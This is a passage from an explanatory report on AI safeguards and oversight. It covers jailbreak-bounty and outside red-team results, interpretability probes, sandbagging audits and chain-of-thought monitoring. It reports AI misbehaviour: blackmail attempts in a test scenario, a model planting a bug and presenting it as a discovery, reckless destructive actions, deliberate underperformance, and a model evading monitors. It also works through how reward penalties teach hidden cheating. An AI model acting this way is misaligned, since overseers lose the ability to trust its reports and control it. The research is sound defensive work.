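| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 500 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody in the programme found an attack on it that got answers to all eight questions. Testers had found four such attacks on the old pair, after an average of 27 hours each, and one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

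The cost figures are reliable, but the vulnerability rates are based on very few events. Testers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. At the old pair's rate of 18.7 per million queries, they would have found about 4.2 on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The 95 per cent interval for the exchange classifier's rate runs from about 1 to 32 per million, and the old rate is well inside it. The final system's interval, from about 0.1 to 28 per million, also includes the old rate.

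The evidence for the newer designs is stronger when their results are combined. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate for the old pair. If the old and new designs were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the new ones would occur between four and five times in 100. However, this calculation assumes that every query is an independent attempt, when one skilled tester can send thousands of queries and find several weaknesses. The newer designs are probably stronger than the old pair, but the results are not enough to rank the newer ones against each other.

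The researchers also changed the tests for the last two versions. They replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward and gave testers sample questions with marking schemes. Some of these changes made the testers' attacks easier, so the real improvement could be larger than the table shows. The classifiers also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little.

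Anthropic built the filters, chose the questions and ran the programme. The testers were outsiders who could earn a bounty by succeeding, which helps, but a bounty attracts only some of the people who might attack a system. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* had called that system "production-grade" and reported that no attack on it had answered all eight questions in comparable detail. The final system now has the same clean record within the bounty programme, and that record deserves caution for the same reason.

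### What outside testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body behind the protein-model study, has also tested the safeguards of several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. The forbidden information they obtained was almost as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's later result for the final system, but it is a good reason to expect that someone will eventually break that system too.

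AISI also measured how long an expert needed to break the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The older model took 10 minutes and the newer one over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the newer model required a new attack, so some of the increase may come from fixing one well-known weakness.

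Two models are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found much less progress for other kinds of request, for some other companies' models and for open-weight models. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the test measured whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have used the answer.

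AISI's seven hours and the 1,736 hours in Anthropic's programme measure different things. AISI timed specialists until they succeeded, while Anthropic added up the hours of everyone who took part, including those who failed. Seven hours is better compared with the 30 hours it took to find the final system's one high-risk vulnerability, and even that attack did not get answers to every question.

A delay of several hours can still be useful. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, and a long series of failed attempts gives the company more chances to notice and ban the account. However, more capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public attack contest, general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their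 defences.

Results from 2026 are mixed. Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that an attack on OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours. Automated attacks have improved too. AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a technique from February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

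The research non-profit FAR.AI tried to compare companies by how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes running the same automated attacks against four leading models to estimate this cost.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
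|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack covering every domain; $24 for cyber alone |

These prices assume a low-effort attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of successful attacks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so the two strongest models have withstood only the ones it ran. Even so, the gap is too wide to dismiss. Someone blocked by one company's filter can try another company's model, which limits how much a single excellent filter can reduce the overall danger.

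### The price of a wider filter

A developer can make any classifier stricter by lowering its threshold, but this also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but the classifiers block anyway. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter should then reach only this band, not the dangerous requests beyond it.

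Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards. It got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic says that the bypass reached only the safety margin, and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic is judging its own product, but comparing the output with that of weaker models is a sensible way to assess how serious a jailbreak is.

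Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The system passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so users can still get an answer.

The margin was even wider in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent. People asking about symptoms or test results benefited most. The filter still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

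Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a further reduction of 60 per cent in false alarms, this time in cybersecurity. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets the newer model look for software vulnerabilities as long as it does not write exploits for them. Requests that once counted as too risky now count as harmless, which lowers the false-alarm rate even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

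## What can engineers learn from a model's internal activity?

The probe in Anthropic's final filter reads the main model's activations to pick out dangerous requests. Engineers also read activations to find out how a model reached an answer, whether it is hiding an ability during a test, or whether training has given it an unintended goal.

A language model computes a separate list of activations for each token at each layer. The first layer's list identifies the token and little else. Each later layer adds the results of its own calculations, and the model converts the last layer's list into a score for every possible next token. The lists in between contain the model's intermediate results, but the numbers have no labels. A concept usually involves many numbers, each of which also contributes to many other concepts.

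### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether activations contain one particular piece of information. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Researchers need examples with known labels to train a probe for deception. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, told models to play an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and saved the activations. Training then adjusts w and b, but not the model under study, until p is high for the dishonest examples and low for the honest ones.

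Suppose activations have only three entries. Let w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) and b = −1.5, which are invented values. For the activation (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the total is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1, so p is 0.75. For (0.5, 1.0, 0.2), the total is −1.26, so p is 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the first activation.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that deception probes exceed 0.96 on clean tests but become fragile when the text differs from their training examples. Adding more writing styles to the training data brought the average to about 0.98 on styles absent from that data. Much of the fragility therefore came from narrow training data, which developers can fix if they know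 what variety to expect.

Deception also takes different forms. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general-purpose probe improved the score by only 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception could improve it by 0.108. They matched the probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is closer to an upper limit than to the gain a developer should expect. The choice of honest and dishonest instructions for training accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in performance. The researchers advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and to train probes for those.

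Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, and a probe flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It catches 95 deceptive answers and wrongly flags 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are correct.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks only for what its training examples define. A sparse autoencoder separates activations into recurring patterns, called features, without needing labels. It turns each activation into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the activation from that list:

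f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The long list is f, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to lower the loss. The first part of the loss is the squared rebuilding error. The second part adds up the entries of f, which penalises using many features, and the constant λ sets the size of this penalty. In this standard form of the method, each feature also has a direction of length 1.

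Sparsity helps because the same activation can have several descriptions. For example, the activation (2, 2) can be rebuilt from features that point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), with an amount of 2 each and a total of 4. A single feature that points along (0.71, 0.71) can also rebuild it, with an amount of about 2.83. The penalty is lower for the single feature, which is useful if the model often produces that diagonal pattern as a unit. If λ is too high, however, the autoencoder drops real detail to reduce the penalty.

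Someone still has to interpret each feature, and a language model often writes the labels. Taylor and colleagues examined the features of an unmodified open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, while it took ability tests. The most active feature had a label about explaining why the assistant cannot fulfil an unethical request, although the model had not refused anything. An auditor could easily have taken the label as a sign that the model was deliberately underperforming.

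### Following a concept to an answer

Finding a feature does not explain how the model got from the question to the answer. Engineers can use an attribution graph to trace this path. The graph draws features as points and joins them with lines. Each line shows an estimate of how much one feature raised or lowered a later feature or the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced another, the Jacobian lens. It translates an activation into words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers calculate it in three steps:

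1. For a thousand ordinary texts, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would alter the last layer's activations at the same token and later ones.
2. They average these effects into a single table of numbers, J, for that layer. Averaging over many texts removes effects that depend on one particular context.
3. They multiply an activation by J and apply the model's own final step, which gives a score for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary.

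The reading is softmax(W · norm(Jh)), where norm rescales the list Jh, W is the table the model already uses to score next tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, although the model had not written down any of these steps.

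### Does the model use what engineers find?

A readable concept may be a by-product that has no effect on the answer. To find out, engineers change the activation and let the remaining layers finish. If v is the concept's direction, with length 1, they can remove the concept by subtracting its share of the activation:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Engineers can also swap the amounts of two concepts in a model's internal activity and leave everything else unchanged. They need a control that makes a different change of similar size, because any large disturbance might alter the answer.

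Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal activity changed its answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this kind of swap on 50 two-step questions. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have used another route or the lens may have captured only part of the concept.

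Another experiment shows why the test is necessary. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task using passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language could be read from the model's internal activity about equally well in all four. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in that activity changed the answer when the model had to name the language or, for example, name a famous author who wrote in it. The swap had almost no effect when the model had to continue the passage or notice a sentence in another language. A probe for "Spanish" would have worked on all four tasks, but the model was using that representation in only two.

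The same method can check whether a model behaves well because it has recognised a test. In one fictional scenario, an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

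If the removal had no effect, all 13 attempts would fall in the altered group about once in 10,000 times. That calculation overstates the certainty because it treats the runs as independent, although they came from just six prompts. Still, recognising the test was probably one cause of the good behaviour. There were other causes too, since the altered model declined to blackmail in 93 per cent of runs.

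### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers who already know a model's flaw can search its activations for words related to that flaw. Audits with planted flaws are a harder test because the investigators do not know what the flaws are.

In a 2025 audit, Samuel Marks and colleagues used a model trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give such recipes higher scores, and it concealed this aim from users. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to establish how much access to a model's internal activity helps.

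Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its activations even on unrelated questions, but never in those of a comparison model without the hidden aim. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which words to look for.

Taylor and colleagues ran a stricter audit for AISI, with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic, on sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability on some tests. The other three were harmless, though two of those had odd behaviours meant to mislead investigators. A secret password restored Cedar and Oak's performance, so the organisers could confirm that both models had the ability.

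A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first 160 person-hours, the team could read transcripts, question the models and use deception probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models, and classified two correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

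AISI describes the study as a test of ten methods. The researchers tried the methods marked with an asterisk only after learning which models were sandbagging.

| Method | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Answers | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar; many false alarms |
| Prompting for better performance | Answers | Unreliable, with false alarms |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Answers | Unreliable |
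| Deception probes | Activations | Flagged Cedar but not Oak; false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes* | Activations | About as useful as deception probes |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Activations | Some suspicious features; value unclear |
| Adding noise to the parameters* | Parameters | Weak and inconsistent signal |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Further training | Restored both sandbaggers' performance; some false alarms |
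| Training on a different test | Further training | Worked for Cedar, failed for Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Further training | Did not restore performance |

Internal access worked better than questioning in this audit. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tests, a more consistent pattern than any other model showed. But the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them, so it relied mainly on questioning and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". A better probe would not have helped much unless the team also had good reason to trust it. The most useful method was training the model on a correct answer, which requires control of the model but no understanding of its activations.

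*AuditBench* suggests the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the model from admitting to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

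With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0 per cent by using a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. On the easiest group of models, the internal tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, while the best external tool reached 86.6 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse.

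The agent often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the planted behaviour was to write fixed answers to coding tests and present them as complete solutions. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In another case, sparse autoencoders raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two external tools reached 15.

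The two studies examined different flaws, which could explain some of their disagreement. Flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, so varied questions are likely to expose it. But a model that deliberately gives wrong answers can look exactly like a less capable one, so its answers may contain no useful evidence. Internal access seems most valuable for this kind of problem, although Taylor and colleagues tested only two such models, both based on the same Llama model.

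### Internal inspection in system cards

In 2026 Anthropic used these methods on its own models before release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles as practical tools in the alignment assessment. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain words.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a case from that assessment in which Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug, inserted one itself and prepared to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it decided to add the bug, before any such word appeared in its text. Such readings help an auditor distinguish an honest mistake from a fabrication, though here the transcript alone would have shown that the model had added the bug.

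Anthropic also suppressed the model's representations of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Opus 4.6 might therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspicion that a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and that suspicion would then also help against real attackers. Mowshowitz suggests that this second explanation should not be very hard to test. The blogger kingjinsight reports that Opus 4.7 similarly became more deceptive when Anthropic suppressed these representations.

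For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic extended the inspection to training. *White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's summary of the methods in the model's system card, describes an automated system that used internal signals to flag unusual training transcripts. It also describes a tool that turns activations into sentences, some of which may be fabricated. Anthropic gave more weight to a concept when it appeared in the tool's output at several points in the text.

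The Anthropic system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware that the actions were transgressive. "Aware" may mean only that the model represented the actions as forbidden. Even so, the finding can help engineers choose a remedy, because explaining a rule again is unlikely to help if the model already represents the rule and acts anyway.

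These findings mainly affected how far Anthropic could trust its behavioural tests. Anthropic did not treat them as a condition of release, and it released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 despite evidence that recognising tests improved their behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and compares the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk.

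An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts were more confident than its methods justified. It says Anthropic underestimated how often the model recognised tests and relied largely on evaluators from the same model family, which may share the model's assumptions. The tool that describes Mythos Preview's activations may also share that model's assumptions, because Anthropic built it from an earlier version of the model.

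### How far can developers rely on these methods?

Explanations of a model's internal activity are incomplete. The concepts that the Jacobian lens can express account for at most a tenth of the variation in activations, and the basic version of the lens handles only concepts that fit in a single token. Continuing a Spanish passage bypassed those concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour might do the same.

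The researchers reply that this small part has a disproportionate effect. In 90 two-step questions, swapping the part of a concept that the lens could express changed 61 per cent of answers as intended. Swapping everything else changed 28 per cent, and only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the expressible part fixed. The lens therefore seems to capture much of what matters in step-by-step reasoning, but it provides much weaker evidence that a model has no harmful habits.

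Tools that take more effort also need to be more useful than simple ones to be worth using. Taylor and colleagues' blue team did not use sparse autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken significant time and effort. When the researchers tried existing ones afterwards, they could not agree on how useful these would have been. Much simpler probes had already flagged Cedar. In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders and an older, simpler lens both added little.

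But a simple tool can miss something that a more elaborate one shows. The older lens found neither "reward" nor "bias" in the model with the hidden objective, while the Jacobian lens found both. Sparse autoencoders can also suggest a problem that nobody thought to train a probe for. It makes sense to start with probes and questioning, and to use the more resource-intensive methods where the results conflict or look suspicious.

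The most serious objection is that nobody knows how many problems these methods miss in real models. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate a detection rate from one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round. Their rules also barred the red team from training models specifically to defeat internal detectors, although earlier research had shown that this was possible. A developer that trains its model against a probe could accidentally teach the model to defeat it, so the developer needs to keep some detectors out of training.

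*AuditBench* provides 56 models with planted behaviours, which make it possible to measure how often an investigator fails. The best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42 per cent of runs. Average success across tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, and Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group most resembles future frontier models. Real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones, because the narrow training used to plant a flaw can leave unusually clear traces.

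Developers may be able to fix sandbagging without detecting it first. Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on correct examples from the test itself before measuring their abilities. This sometimes improves honest models too, which makes it harder for an auditor to tell which models are sandbagging but does no harm when the aim is to measure what a model can do. The method may fail if a model behaves well during training and sandbags again elsewhere. Developers may also lack correct examples for open-ended work such as research.

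## How far can a model's written reasoning be trusted?

A chain of thought is usually in ordinary words, so anyone with access to it can read it, whereas reading a model's activations takes special tools and researchers often disagree about what the results mean. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model checks this text for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage, ideally before the model acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations, recommends investing in the method but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may not last.

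### Why the text can reveal a plan

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it produces the next token. To carry out more, it has to write down an intermediate result, which then becomes part of its input. The model in the earlier experiment worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, but a calculation with hundreds of dependent steps would not fit within its layers.

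The same limit applies to harmful plans. A model that has to get past several obstacles will probably need to write down part of its plan, where a monitor can read it, but it may be able to give a wrong answer on purpose without writing any reasoning. Monitoring written reasoning therefore works best on misbehaviour that is hard to carry out, and it covers less as models learn to do more without writing.

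The written reasoning also has to stay readable. In a discussion of OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, one reader pointed to reasoning that left out many small words: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." A monitor can still follow this, but it might not be able to follow much heavier shorthand.

### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

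A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to work out something important about the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model is given a note that a professor favours option B, and picks B because of the note, but writes only a plausible chemical argument. The reasoning is unfaithful, and it does not reveal the note's influence to a monitor. Suppose instead that a coding model settles on a shortcut in its activations and only afterwards writes that it will just make the tests pass. That sentence might fail a strict test of faithfulness because it did not cause the decision, but it is enough for a monitor to detect the shortcut.

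*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for testing the two properties separately. The difference matters most when a monitor finds nothing. A written plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate even if the rest of the reasoning is unreliable, but the absence of such evidence is reassuring only if the model would have written something incriminating when misbehaving.

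Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for successful monitoring, with something developers could report about each.

| Condition | How it can fail | What developers could report |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists and the model needs it for complex tasks | The model reasons in its activations instead | Outside access to the reasoning and details of the model's design |
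| People can read it | It drifts away from human language | A legibility score |
| It is faithful | The model justifies an answer it reached another way | Scores on a set of faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak | The share of harmful behaviour it misses |
| It adds something to watching actions | The reasoning is too poor to help | The difference in performance with and without it |

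A monitor does not strictly need the model's reasoning to be faithful, as the coding example shows. Requiring faithfulness makes more sense for a developer who wants to treat clean reasoning as evidence that a model is safe.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, uses three kinds of test:

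- An intervention test changes the input, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to work out from the reasoning whether the change affected the answer.
- A process test uses a problem that the model can solve only in certain ways. The monitor has to identify which one it used.
- An outcome-property test uses behaviour that researchers can check from the result, such as whether the model completed a forbidden side task. The monitor has to infer this from the reasoning.

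A common measure of a monitor is recall, the share of real cases of misbehaviour that it catches. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of 200 runs, and a monitor with access to the model's reasoning flags 45 of those and 15 of the 150 harmless runs. Its recall is 90 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. A monitor that flagged every run would have perfect recall, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate. If a monitor given only the model's actions catches 30 of the 50 at the same false-alarm rate, its recall is 60 per cent, so access to the reasoning adds 30 percentage points.

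The researchers found that reading the reasoning worked better than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Monitoring also improved when the researchers asked the model follow-up questions and read its reasoning about them. OpenAI has since released data and code for the tests so that other developers can report their own results, although some of the tests rely on private data.

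Another set of tests, CoT-Control, measures whether a model can control its written reasoning when instructed to. A model that cannot do this is unlikely to be able to hide anything there. The set has over 14,000 tasks, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports results from March 2026, with success rates ranging from 0.1 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most models below 10 per cent. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8 to 69.3 per cent of the time. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning acknowledged the use of a forbidden word but went on to repeat the word four times.

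In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI said it was reassured by how little control models have over their written reasoning. It was no longer reassured after it tested GPT-6 Astra about six months later.

### What happens when developers reward good-looking reasoning?

A developer who finds a model planning to cheat may be tempted to penalise such reasoning during reinforcement learning. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for passing a set of tests, and a grader that reads its reasoning subtracts 0.8 for any mention of cheating. With invented chances of passing, the average rewards are:

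| Behaviour | Chance of passing | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 40% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 100% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |

Penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning may seem to work at first, because an honest attempt receives a higher reward than open cheating. But once the model happens to cheat without mentioning it, training strongly reinforces that behaviour. The model still cheats, and the developer has lost the evidence that revealed the problem. Davies and Bearman likewise warn that penalising particular content encourages models to hide bad intentions without changing their behaviour.

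The usual remedy is a rule that automated graders must not see the reasoning during training. Monitors may still read it, as long as their findings do not affect the reward. Monitorability is an engineering property, but it then lasts only while every team that writes a grader follows the rule, including teams that do not work on safety.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its rule against grading models' reasoning during training. Some graders had access to the reasoning of models it later released. According to OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, the grading was limited, the company fixed the faulty reward pathways, and it found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*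 and mostly agreed with the analysis.

That is reassuring about a small amount of accidental grading, but it does not show how much would be safe. The accidental grading did not require anyone at OpenAI to decide to break the rule, so telling staff about the rule is not enough. A developer can also check the software, for example by scoring the same answer with different chains of thought attached. If the score changes in a consistent way, the grader is probably reading the reasoning.

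There is some dispute about whether the rule should be absolute. Process supervision rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes that future research might favour this method even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor. That would be a reasonable trade if the method made models much safer, but a developer would need another way to verify that they were safer.

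### What the AI Security Institute found

In May 2026 Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI on how people audit, monitor and investigate AI systems. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the literature. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

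AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, groups the evidence available to overseers into four sources: internal activations, chains of thought, external actions and messages between AI agents. (The report's abstract uses a different division, with five.) The summary identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. Some are already visible, such as models recognising tests and changing their behaviour, while others, such as a switch to designs that reason without text, are still possibilities. Several could happen together, and developers might not notice because they do not routinely track many of the relevant properties.

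The report relies largely on expert judgement, and its warning is more about the future than the present. Its lead author, Jordan Taylor, wrote in a personal note that oversight currently seemed "pretty decent" and that monitors or the models' own admissions could usually expose deliberate misbehaviour. He added that overseers may be working in unusually easy conditions.

By December AISI had measurements from its own pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The evidence can include actions and outputs as well as reasoning, and monitoring should catch honest mistakes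 too. The primer cautions that researchers still don't have a good understanding of how well many of the techniques work.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two months before the GPT-6.2 version that SecureBio tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

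*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes further results from the system card. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Astra could make its reasoning less monitorable on request, but not more monitorable.

OpenAI says these findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which it instructs the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. When testers gave it a secret mathematical task that required written reasoning, a monitor looking for such tasks always detected it. The company concludes that the risk may mostly concern misbehaviour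 that needs little reasoning.

The qualification is fair for the evasion results but does not cover the whole decline. The system card also describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A full-context monitor sees both reasoning and actions. The commentary adds that a model could reason in writing about the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task and leave out the rest, so the risk may extend beyond tasks that need no reasoning.

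The evidence that Astra behaves better is also somewhat circular. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches fell from 90 to 45 per cent, the number of correct flags would halve without any change in behaviour. A fall that large is unlikely when the monitor also sees the model's actions, and OpenAI has other evidence from behavioural tests, but a drop in flags is weaker evidence when the model has become harder to monitor.

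AISI also tested Astra before release. It found that the model was much better than earlier GPT models at solving problems without written reasoning, but cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics questions in training. AISI did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it could say less about whether the model could evade monitors in practice.

OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to greater intelligence and ruled out direct pressure on the reasoning and changes in the model's design. The commentary finds the drop too large for that explanation. It suggests other possible causes, including training data that now contains many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought, which a rule about graders would not prevent.

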